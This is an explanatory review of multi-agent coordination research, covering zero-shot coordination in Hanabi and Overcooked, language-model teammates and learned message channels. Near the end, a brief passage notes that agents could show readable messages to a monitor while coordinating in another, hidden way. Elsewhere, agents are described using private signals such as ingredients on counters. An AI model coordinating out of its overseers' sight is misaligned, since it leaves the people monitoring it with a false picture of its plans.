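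Someone also has to specify which parts of the game are interchangeable. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note that finding these parts automatically is computationally hard. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn suitable transformations, including some that go beyond relabelling. Agents trained with 11 of these transformations averaged 23.59 points in Hanabi when paired with transformed versions of their partners.

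In soccer, a designer could show each player either the real field or its mirror image. Two teammates could then no longer use the rule "the left player goes" to decide who takes a ball exactly halfway between them. The mirroring wouldn't give them another rule, so they would have to react to each other's first steps.

### Taking a hint at face value

A Hanabi hint that a card is green proves its colour, but the inference that the card is playable depends on a convention. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, developed a training method that separates the fact from the inference:

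1. Choose a fixed policy for interpreting past moves, usually one that acts at random.
2. At each turn, estimate the hidden cards as if that policy had made all the earlier moves. A random player is no more likely to hint at a green card when it is playable, so the hint is evidence only of the card's colour.
3. Choose the action that leads to the best result if everyone follows the newly learned policy from now on.

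The value of a player's position, given its history h, is therefore

V(h) = Σ P(s | h, random past) × V(s)

where the sum runs over the possible hidden situations s, and V(s) is the average future score when everyone uses the new policy.

A small game shows why the different assumptions about past and future matter. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or off for free, give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Self-play pairs use the light, but about half of them learn the opposite code from the rest, so players from different pairs score either 10 or −10 together. If Alice expected Bob to guess at random, she would end the game for 1 point. With off-belief learning, she ignores any private meaning of the light but expects Bob to act sensibly on what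 he sees. She therefore gives up 5 points to show him the animal, and they score 5 whether or not they trained together.

In Hanabi, agents trained with this method averaged 20.92 points when playing with copies of themselves, without relying on conventions. The best agents that use conventions score about 24, so conventions add roughly three points.

Training can then bring conventions back in a controlled way. The first set of agents becomes the fixed policy for training a second set, which interprets past moves as those of players who share useful facts. Repeating this gives higher levels:

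| Method | With own copy | Cross-play | With an imitation of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 4 matches other-play with familiar partners and does much better with unfamiliar ones. Separate runs develop nearly the same conventions because they build them from the same fixed policy, in the same order. Designers therefore still need to agree on that policy and the number of levels.

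The method also assumes that players take turns. When they act at the same time, as in the lever game, it reduces to ordinary self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest putting simultaneous moves into an artificial order, but the order can change what the agents learn. This is a problem in soccer and Dota 2, where everyone moves at once. Training also has to simulate what a player can't see, which is harder for a battlefield than for a hand of five cards.

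### A pool of imperfect partners

Another approach is to accept that strangers will have different habits and train for the differences. DJ Strouse and colleagues did this in Overcooked with fictitious co-play, which they introduced in 2021 in *Collaborating with humans without human data*:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play. Some might learn to walk clockwise around a counter and others anticlockwise.
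2. Save three versions of each agent: the untrained network, one that earns about half the final reward, and the finished agent. This makes a pool of 96 partners.
3. Freeze the pool and train a new agent with partners drawn from it. The partners can't learn any more, so the new agent has to do all the adapting.

In one study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a variety of agents. Teams with a co-play agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with an agent trained by self-play, in an ordinary population, or with an imitation of human players. People also preferred the co-play agents. These agents spent the most time moving, which suggests that they and their partners blocked each other less. They also used both cooking pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

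When the half-trained and untrained partners were removed from the training pool, leaving 32 finished agents, the new agent did much worse. Its deliveries per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with an imitation of a human player, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner. Much of the benefit therefore came from practice with partners who stand around or make mistakes, and exposure to the finished agents' conventions was not enough by itself.

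The pool of training partners also has to cover what people want to do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, although onion soup is more efficient. All the partners in the pool learned to make onion soup, so the agent trained with them ruins the person's tomato soup.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a method that trains partners to use different conventions. In its Overcooked study, people scored higher with the resulting agent than with an expert human partner, with whom they averaged 3.25.

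### Conventions or unfamiliar situations?

If half-trained partners help so much, perhaps the self-play agents in Overcooked failed with strangers simply because they met unfamiliar situations, not because their conventions were incompatible. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested this by training ten agents separately in each kitchen. At intervals, the researchers paired the agents with one another, recorded moments from these games, and used them as starting points for more self-play, so agents from different runs still never trained together. An agent might now start with plates on counters where its own copy would never have left them.

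| Kitchen | Self-play: own copy | Self-play: cross-play | With recorded starts: own copy | With recorded starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shared room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Ring-shaped corridor | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Cooks in separate rooms | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Circuit around a long counter | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners nearly disappeared for cooks in separate rooms and shrank by more than half on the circuit. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the original problem came from situations the agents had never faced in training. For example, an agent that keeps pushing forward when it meets someone head-on may never have learned to step aside, which it can do without both partners agreeing to walk clockwise.

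This explanation doesn't fully account for the results in the ring, where both cooks have to go round the same way and a gap of 71 points remained. The recorded starts also came from all ten agents, so the runs shared some experience, which could have pushed the agents towards similar habits. The partners in this test were other agents, so it is only indirect evidence about the earlier failures with people.

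Gessler and colleagues then designed kitchens where broad experience isn't enough. In these, only one cook can see which recipe to make, and delivering the wrong dish loses points. In some kitchens, this cook can pay to press a button that reveals the recipe. Others have no button, but both cooks find out whether each delivery was correct, so they can work out a code as they play. The scores below come from one kitchen of each type:

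| Method | Button: own copy | Button: cross-play | Feedback only: own copy | Feedback only: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 | −55 | 194 | −30 |
| Self-play with recorded starts | 156 | −17 | 137 | −12 |
| Other-play | 122 | 4 | 175 | −11 |
| Fictitious co-play | 64 | 46 | 95 | 23 |

Self-play agents avoided the penalty for pressing the button by using private signals, such as putting an ingredient on a particular counter. Strangers misread the signals and either stopped working or kept delivering the wrong dish. Fictitious co-play did best with strangers here but scored poorly overall. Gessler and colleagues point out that its pool of training partners was fairly small and that the agents had never trained with copies of themselves.

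### Changing the kitchen

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained each agent only with its own copy, but constantly changed the kitchen they worked in, using a generator that could produce about 10¹⁷ solvable layouts. Memorising a route is useless when the kitchen keeps changing, but keeping out of the other cook's way helps in almost every layout.

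Eighty people then played with these agents and others, half in the ring kitchen and half in the circuit kitchen. The cross-environment agents had never seen either kitchen, but they outscored self-play and fictitious co-play agents that had trained there. They scored lower than agents trained in those kitchens with E3T, a method that adds random moves to the partner's play and teaches the agent to predict its partner.

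People still rated the cross-environment agents as the best teammates and collided with them least. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that adapts to a person can score lower when the person's plan is poor. An agent that ignores the plan may deliver more soup but annoy its partner more.

In 100 new kitchens, agents trained with fictitious co-play or E3T scored nothing with unfamiliar partners, while the cross-environment agents could cooperate. Training the cross-environment agents further in one kitchen improved their cross-play there but made them worse in new kitchens.

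Changing the kitchen may work for the same reason as the recorded starts, since both expose an agent to more situations. That doesn't mean it would solve the hidden-recipe kitchens, where two competent cooks can still interpret an onion on the counter differently.

### Learning from human players

Tests with people are expensive and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues built artificial Hanabi partners that imitate people (*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, 2025). For the two-player game, they trained networks on 101,096 human games, then improved them by reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from human play. Researchers who enter the challenge get a small sample of the human games and one run of 1,000 test games.

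Off-belief learning at level 4 had the highest average score in the two-player game, 21.04, although it used no human data. An agent trained with a model that imitated the sample games scored 19.41. Fictitious co-play scored 14.01, other-play 13.91 and ordinary self-play 10.16. The artificial partners averaged 22.76 when they played with each other.

Half of the other-play agent's games ended with at least 19 points, so its low average must come from some very bad games. In this challenge, a team that makes three mistakes scores 0, so a few misread hints can ruin a game even if the agent understands its partner most of the time.

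These partners stand in for one online community, whose players follow a published family of conventions. Designers can also give an agent such conventions directly. In *Augmenting the action space with conventions to improve multi-agent cooperation in Hanabi*, Bredell, Engelbrecht and Schoeman (2024) added human conventions to the agent's list of possible actions. When one player starts a convention, its teammates can choose to continue it. This improved play with both familiar and unfamiliar agents, but the players must agree on the conventions beforehand, much as in Stone and Veloso's locker-room agreement.

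With enough human data, agents can be better than people at playing with strangers. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two Hanabi agents built on human data scored higher with unfamiliar human players than experts with over 500 hours of experience did. The experts were at some disadvantage because many advanced players mostly play with people they know and refine their strategies together.

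### Language models as teammates

A language model can play a game from a written description, without training on the game. This didn't work very well at first. In the two-player human-AI challenge, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.43, or 9.91 when it was given a description of the human conventions, though it played only 100 games in each case.

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found that models mostly from GPT-5.2's generation failed even in very small games. In the cat-and-dog game, Gemini 3 Pro switched the light on to signal a cat, but GPT-5.2 reasoned that "on" naturally meant a dog and guessed wrong. They would have earned 5 points if Gemini had given up points to show GPT-5.2 the animal.

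All the players then received the same short written principles, which warned against arbitrary conventions. In this game, the models now consistently paid to show the animal. In other games, the principles made them too cautious, and they kept choosing the safe option when they could have worked out a convention during play. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5.6 Sol paid to show the animal far less often than GPT-5.2.

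*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, published on 30 November 2026, reported much stronger results. Language models were told to write game-playing programs that would cooperate well with independently developed partners. They tested each program with copies of itself and revised it. The programs achieved the best cross-play scores so far in all six hidden-recipe kitchens tested. In the button kitchen, programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote in separate runs averaged 137 when playing together, compared with 46 for fictitious co-play. In the kitchen with only feedback, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 218, compared with 23. Some of the programs formed conventions with their partners during the game.

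Hayler and colleagues had also tested models that wrote programs, with poor results. Those models were older and wrote each program in one go, without testing and revising it.

Hanabi was harder for the new programs. Given a written description of human conventions, they played better than earlier methods with a bot that follows those conventions, but worse than the best agents when paired with copies of themselves. A combined method trained a network by self-play while keeping its choices close to a program's. The network roughly matched the best agents when playing with familiar partners and scored highest with the human-like bots.

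The models' shared background may partly substitute for a prior agreement. They all received the same rules and the same instruction to play in a way that suits unknown partners, and language models learn from much of the same text.

### What flexibility costs

Other-play lost almost nothing with familiar partners in Hanabi, but 32 points in the button kitchen. Whether such a loss is worthwhile depends on how often an agent meets strangers. If q is the share of its games with a stranger,

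average score = (1 − q) × score with own copy + q × cross-play score

In the button kitchen, self-play agents score 154 with their own copies and −55 with strangers, while other-play agents score 122 and 4. Other-play therefore has the higher average score only if more than about 35% of the games are with strangers. GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 138 with their own copies and 137 with programs from other runs, so they have a higher average than self-play once about 8% of the games are with strangers.

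A small loss of strength can matter more when a team faces opponents. On the rating scale from the capture-the-flag tournament, a team that drops 100 points wins only 36% of its games against a team it used to match.

Opponents can also exploit a style that is easy for strangers to follow. Suppose a soccer player always passes to the teammate with the most space. An unfamiliar teammate can anticipate this, but so can a defender, who might leave one player open and wait for the pass. A private convention can hide the team's plan from opponents, as a shared list of coin tosses does.

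However, training against opponents may prevent some of the narrow habits that these remedies address, as the capture-the-flag agents' success with strangers suggested. Jha and colleagues argue that each side in a contest gains by exploiting the other, so both keep creating new situations, while two cooks with a successful routine have no such reason to change it.

Among the team-against-team systems described here, the capture-the-flag system also comes closest to using these remedies, because its agents trained with different teammates and on different maps. Hu and colleagues leave applying off-belief learning to competitive games for future work.

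Other-play would be fairly easy to try in two-a-side soccer. Researchers could train some teams with randomly mirrored views and others without, then have both groups play the same opponents. Matches with familiar teammates would show how much the mirroring weakens a team, and matches with teammates from other training runs would show how much it helps agents play with strangers.

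## What would a message channel add?

Teammates can use a message channel to agree on a choice or to pass on something that only one of them can see. They can often settle their choices before the match instead, but a plan made in advance can't include what a teammate will see later.

### Two attackers and a defender

Suppose two attackers each choose the top or bottom of the field at the same moment that a defender chooses which side to guard. The attackers score only if they both choose the unguarded side.

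Let p be the chance that the first attacker goes to the top and q the chance that the second does. If they choose independently, they score with probability pq when the defender guards the bottom and (1 − p)(1 − q) when the defender guards the top. A defender who knows their habits will guard the side that gives the smaller number. The two numbers multiplied together are

p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)

Neither p(1 − p) nor q(1 − q) can exceed 1/4, so the product can't exceed 1/16 and the smaller number can't exceed 1/4. The attackers reach 1/4 if each tosses a separate coin.

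If each attacker tosses its own coin, they go to different sides half the time. They can avoid this by sharing one coin toss that the defender can't see, and both going to the top on heads and to the bottom on tails. They then score with probability 1/2, whichever side the defender guards. They can't guarantee more, because a defender who also tosses a coin will block them half the time.

Sharing a coin matters more in larger teams. If five attackers must all pick the open side, separate coins give them a 1/32 chance, while a shared coin still gives them 1/2. They could also stay together by always going to the top, but a defender who noticed would guard the top every time.

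*Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* (Cacciamani, Celli and colleagues, 2021) uses a game with the same structure to show a limit of ordinary multi-agent training. Networks that act separately make their random choices independently, so they can't guarantee more than 1/4. The paper's remedy is to draw a random signal before each game and give it to both networks, which learn what to do for each signal. Agents trained this way learned the coordinated solution in games where earlier methods had failed.

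### A scout who can see the defender

Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller worked out the theory of such teams in 1997. They studied teammates who share a payoff but can't coordinate their random choices, and asked what result such a team can guarantee against an adversary. Celli and Gatti (2017), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, extended this to games with several moves and compared three cases:

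- The teammates never communicate.
- They agree on a plan before play, which can include shared random draws.
- They agree on a plan and also exchange messages during play.

Having a plan never lowers the payoff a team can guarantee, and neither does adding messages to that plan.

In the attackers' game, neither attacker sees anything that the other doesn't, so they can coordinate as well with the shared coin as they could by sending messages. But suppose the team gains a scout who sees which side the defender has chosen before the attackers move, and who can only send messages. A single bit, meaning "top" or "bottom", then lets the attackers score every time.

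| Team | No coordination | Plan before play | Plan and messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two attackers | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two attackers and a scout | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

Messages improve on the best plan only when teammates see different things and the difference affects what they should do. A channel would therefore have added little for OpenAI Five's heroes, which received nearly the same description of the match. It could have added much more for the capture-the-flag agents, because each had only a narrow view of a maze. The professional testers who beat those agents on a fixed map had a plan and could also send messages.

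The scout is an extreme case. Celli and Gatti also generated random games in which two teammates faced an adversary. In games with 2,048 possible endings, messages could multiply the team's guaranteed result by more than 45, but the average gain was less than a factor of two. The payoffs were random, so few of these games would have depended on a fact hidden from the player who needed it. Messages could help much more in a game designed around scouting.

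Messages also make it easier to calculate a good strategy. Celli and Gatti proved that finding the best strategy for a team with messages takes a manageable amount of computation, because the team can act as a single player who knows everything its members know. Without messages, the plan has to work for every combination of what the teammates might separately see, and the best plan is much harder to find.

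Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, made this more precise for two opposing teams that can plan but can't communicate during play. In their method, the size of the calculation is at most proportional to

N × (b + 1)^(k + 1)

where N is the number of positions in the game, b is the largest number of actions available at any point, and k measures how much the teammates' information differs. With two actions, each increase of 1 in k triples this limit. In their experiments, the method was much faster than earlier ones when k was low. These are results about calculating optimal strategies, so they don't show how well trained neural networks would do with or without a channel.

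### Learning what to send

If designers add a channel but don't assign meanings to the messages, the agents have to learn a code, which is hard to do by trial and error. A scout earns nothing for sending a useful message until the attackers respond correctly, and the attackers have no reason to respond until the messages are useful.

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared two ways to learn a code. One, called RIAL, treats sending a message as another action and rewards it like any other. The other, DIAL, connects the agents' networks during training:

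1. The sender's network outputs a number, which goes directly into the receiver's network.
2. The receiver acts, and the training algorithm calculates how far its estimate of future reward was wrong.
3. The algorithm works backwards through the receiver's network to find how a different message would have reduced the error.
4. It continues into the sender's network and adjusts the sender's parameters to produce a better message next time.

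The sender therefore learns which change to its message would have helped, even when the team earned no reward.

During a match, the agents can send only one bit at a time. To prepare them for this, training adds noise to the sender's number m and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

- in training, message = 1 / (1 + e^−(m + noise))
- in a match, message = 1 if m is above 0, and otherwise 0

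With this much noise, the receiver can hardly distinguish 0.3 from −0.3, so the sender learns to output large positive or negative numbers. These keep their meaning when the program turns them into bits.

One test was a version of a riddle in which a randomly chosen prisoner visits a room with a light switch each day. Only the visitor can see or change the switch, and the visitor can announce that every prisoner has now been in the room. The team scores 1 if the announcement is true and −1 if it is false. With three prisoners, both methods learned the best possible strategy within 5,000 games and clearly beat agents without a channel. In DIAL's solution, the switch showed from the third day on whether one or two prisoners had already visited.

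With four prisoners, DIAL learned fastest when the agents shared one network. RIAL agents with separate networks did no better than agents without a message channel. Sharing a network helps because the same parameters both produce and interpret the messages.

In another game, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to guess the other's. They could exchange four useful bits, enough for 16 messages. DIAL learned a binary code for the ten digits, while RIAL failed to learn. Without messages, an agent would guess right a tenth of the time.

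Foerster and colleagues chose these games because they require communication. The results show that agents can learn a code, but they don't show how much a code would help in a game like soccer, where players can see much of what they need to know.

### Averaging everyone's numbers

CommNet, another system from 2016, doesn't limit messages to bits. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, gave each agent a list of internal numbers, h, and let it receive the average of the other agents' lists before acting:

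cⱼ = average of h over all agents except j

new hⱼ = f(hⱼ, cⱼ)

Here f is a neural network that all the agents share. The cross-hero pool in OpenAI Five works similarly but takes the largest number instead of the average. Training adjusts what each agent sends according to how that affects the others' actions, as in DIAL.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared CommNet with agents that had no channel:

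| Task | No channel | CommNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pull five different levers (share of levers pulled) | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Traffic junction (games with a collision) | 9.4% | 1.6% |
| Five-against-five combat (games won) | 44.3% | 49.5% |
| Combat with a wider view and a simpler network (games won) | 60.5% | 73.0% |

In the lever task, a program draws five agents from a pool of 500, and each must pull a different lever while knowing only its own number. Comparing agents with and without a channel on this task overstates what the channel adds, because even after training, the agents without one did worse than chance. Agents choosing at random would cover 67% of the levers on average.

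In the traffic junction game, up to ten cars must cross without colliding, and each sees only the squares next to it. Messages helped more when the cars could see less, as the theory predicts, because cars that see less have more to learn from one another. With no view of other cars at all, cars using CommNet still avoided collisions in 90% of games.

Even with a message channel, the cars relied partly on rules that needed no messages. Cars coming from the left never gave way to the others, and most messages were numbers close to zero. Some of the stronger messages came from cars at particular places and coincided with another car braking.

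The combat task is the closest to team games such as Dota 2 and capture the flag, but its results are less clear. The 49.5% average comes from five training runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points. The wider view improved results more consistently. It also didn't make messages less valuable, which suggests that the agents still had useful things to share about events outside their view.

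The gain from a channel also depends on how agents learn to use it. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues made the cars learn separate symbols by trial and error, 8.4% of games had a collision, only slightly fewer than without messages. At an easier junction, the same method cut the collision rate from 15.8% to 1.1%.

In another version of the junction, agents without a channel avoided collisions in only about 30% of games, according to *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023). An earlier study reached 93% by letting agents send 128 internal numbers. Much shorter messages through a limited channel also brought a large improvement. Messages can therefore help much more in one version of a game than in another.

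Later systems learned when and with whom to communicate instead of broadcasting all the time. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) describes several that use gates to block unnecessary messages or learn a network of connections between agents. It also notes that DIAL and CommNet were tested with few agents.

### Messages that nobody uses

A message can contain useful information without affecting the agent that receives it. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained pairs of agents in very small games with a free message channel. In some cases, an agent's messages made its next action easier to predict, but its partner ignored them.

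Training can accidentally produce messages that are related to the sender's actions but have never increased the team's reward. This can happen when a network uses the same internal numbers to choose an action and a message. Lowe and colleagues therefore distinguish positive signalling, where messages depend on what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does.

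Several tests for these use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I = Σ p(x, y) × log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))]

Suppose x is one of two equally likely messages and y is one of two actions. The mutual information between x and y is 1 bit if the action always follows the message, 0.19 bits if it follows the message three times in four, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

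When y is the sender's own next action, the measure is called speaker consistency and tests only signalling. When y is the receiver's next action, the measure is called instantaneous coordination. It tests listening but can fail to detect it. Suppose a soccer player always announces which wing it will run to. Its teammate should follow half the time and take the other wing the rest of the time. A teammate that always responds correctly will go left half the time whichever wing is announced, so its actions look unrelated to the messages when averaged over all situations.

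Lowe and colleagues propose a test called the causal influence of communication, which avoids this problem. The researcher holds one situation fixed, gives the receiver each possible message in turn, and calculates how its action probabilities change. The researcher then averages the results over situations. In the soccer example, the measured influence would be 1 bit if both announcements were equally likely. The method resembles the soccer test in which Liu and colleagues changed only a teammate's position.

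*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) also recommends this causal test, because a receiver can ignore even very informative messages. But the test doesn't show whether listening helps, since a player that always runs to the wrong wing when it hears a message would also score highly.

Lowe and colleagues accept that a team's agents must be using a message channel somehow if the team earns more reward with the channel than without it. Scrambling a trained team's messages instead measures how much the team has come to depend on them. The team's score might drop sharply even if a team trained without a channel could play equally well.

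### Signalling through position

Players can also inform teammates through their positions. *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (Grupen, Lee and Selman, 2022) studies this with three pursuers that try to catch a faster evader. The playing area wraps around, so an agent that leaves on one side returns on the other. The pursuers have no message channel, but each sees the positions of its teammates and the evader.

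Slow pursuers almost never catch anything by accident, so training started with pursuers that were 20% faster than the evader and gradually slowed them down. At first they also practised chasing the evader in a straight line. The researchers then compared the trained pursuers with three other teams:

- Greedy pursuers ran straight at the evader and ignored one another.
- Pursuers trained without seeing their teammates learned fixed roles, such as always approaching from the left.
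- Pursuers that followed a hand-written strategy tried to surround the evader and adjusted to one another's positions.

The trained pursuers that could see one another caught the evader even when they moved at half its speed. The others were already failing at 80% of its speed. The comparison with the fixed-role team helps distinguish following a convention from responding to teammates. Fixed roles worked while the pursuers were fast enough, but slower pursuers had to adjust as the chase developed.

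Grupen and colleagues measured the signalling by calculating the mutual information between one pursuer's move and a teammate's next move. It reached 0.375 bits per step for the successful team and at most 0.15 bits for the others. If each pursuer had only two equally likely moves, one could predict a teammate's next move correctly about 84% of the time at 0.375 bits and about 72% of the time at 0.15 bits.

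These figures don't prove that one pursuer's move caused another's. The greedy pursuers' score also rose slightly at low speeds, although they ignored one another. They were all chasing the same evader and sometimes formed a triangle around it by accident. Grupen and colleagues call this phantom coordination. The capture results are stronger evidence, because the team that couldn't see its teammates did much worse.

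Position is a limited signal. A pursuer can only show that it has blocked the left side by going there, and it can't easily tell its teammates about something they can't see.

### Taking the messages away

A channel can also be useful in training even if the agents won't have one in the match. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *From Explicit Communication to Tacit Cooperation*, tested this in StarCraft battles with a method called TACO. At first, each agent receives information from its teammates' networks. Meanwhile, it learns to reconstruct that information from its own history. The agent acts on a mixture:

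input = α × real message + (1 − α) × reconstructed message

The weight α starts at 1 and falls to 0 during training. By the end, each agent acts only on its own reconstruction, and no messages pass between the networks.

In six test battles, TACO's results were close to those of a similar system that kept its message channel, and in one battle they were better. Standard methods that had never used messages did poorly in the hardest battles. Messages can therefore help agents find a good way to play that they can later follow without sending any.

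However, these battles come from the original StarCraft benchmark, where agents could often win knowing only how much time had passed. When a battle unfolds in much the same way each time, agents can easily reconstruct what a teammate would have sent. The method can't recover information that leaves no trace in an agent's own view. If the scout's messages stopped, attackers who couldn't see the defender would again score half the time.

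### Commands that people can read

People can't interpret a list of 50 numbers during a match. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, therefore gave agents a channel based on signals that human players already use. They tested it in Honor of Kings, where players can drag a button onto a small map to suggest a plan. The system works like this:

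1. A program turns each human signal into a command with a place, an event and a time limit, such as "go to the dragon and attack it until it is dead". The map has 144 possible places.
2. A network that has learned from human players' commands produces a similar command for each agent.
3. All the people and agents receive all the commands.
4. Each agent estimates how valuable each command is for it to follow, picks the best and keeps to it until the next round of communication. The time limit is usually 20 seconds, long enough for people to complete about 80% of such plans.

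The agents need to choose which commands to follow because a command that is good for one player may be bad for another. A hero near the dragon might join the attack while another defends a distant lane. Gao and colleagues warn that agents could lose the game if they followed human commands at random.

When an agent accepts a human command, the system keeps the location but replaces the requested event with whatever the agent's policy selects there. "Come and kill the dragon" therefore becomes little more than "come here". This made training easier because the designers didn't need a separate reward for every possible event. But a person who asks for help with the dragon may find that the agent does something else when it arrives.

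Gao and colleagues report that the agents worked reasonably well with human teammates of different skill levels and in teams with different numbers of people. They also report that earlier agents, which could beat strong players but had no message channel, did not perform well alongside people. The messages may not explain all of the improvement. The new agents had also learned, from human commands, where people tend to go, which could make them easier to play with even without messages.

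### Comparing teams with and without a channel

Recent experiments don't always separate the effect of messages from other advantages. In Hösch and colleagues' shooting game from June 2026, the team directed by a language model beat agents that could each see only their own view, but the directed team had better information as well as a message channel.

Agents can also send signals without a channel. In Gessler and colleagues' 2025 study, the cooks used ingredients on counters as a private code. A channel may therefore add less than expected if agents can turn ordinary moves into messages.

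A useful channel doesn't need much capacity. In the Honor of Kings system, choosing one of 144 places takes about 7.2 bits, and each choice lasts about 20 seconds. Hösch and colleagues' language model chose among four instructions twice a second, which is at most 4 bits per second for each player. CommNet's agents could send 50 numbers at every step, but most were close to zero. The scout needs only one bit because a single fact determines what the attackers should do.

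Human teammates can often understand an ordinary move more easily than a learned message. A player can see that an agent is carrying a flag home, but can't tell what the 37th number in a CommNet message means. Designed commands are readable and can also reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. But readable messages can mislead someone monitoring the team if the agents ignore them and coordinate in another way.

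Learned messages also create a new way for teammates to misunderstand each other, because a learned code is a convention. Suppose a scout from one training run sends 1 for "top", while the attackers come from another run where 1 means "bottom". The attackers will run at the defender every time and never score, although they could have scored half the time by ignoring the scout and choosing a side with a shared coin flip. If each code is equally likely, attackers who listen to a scout from another run will score half the time on average, no better than with the plan without messages.

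Moves can be easier for strangers to interpret than arbitrary symbols, because moves have consequences in the game. Goodman gives this as the reason agents learned similar codes in separate runs of the prisoner's dilemma tournament. In a message channel, the number 1 is no better a name for "top" than for "bottom".

*Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) addresses this by randomising the channel during training, much as other-play shuffles the colours in Hanabi. Gao and colleagues avoid the problem more simply, by fixing the meanings of their agents' commands in advance. An agent from another laboratory could join such a team only if its designers had adopted the same commands.
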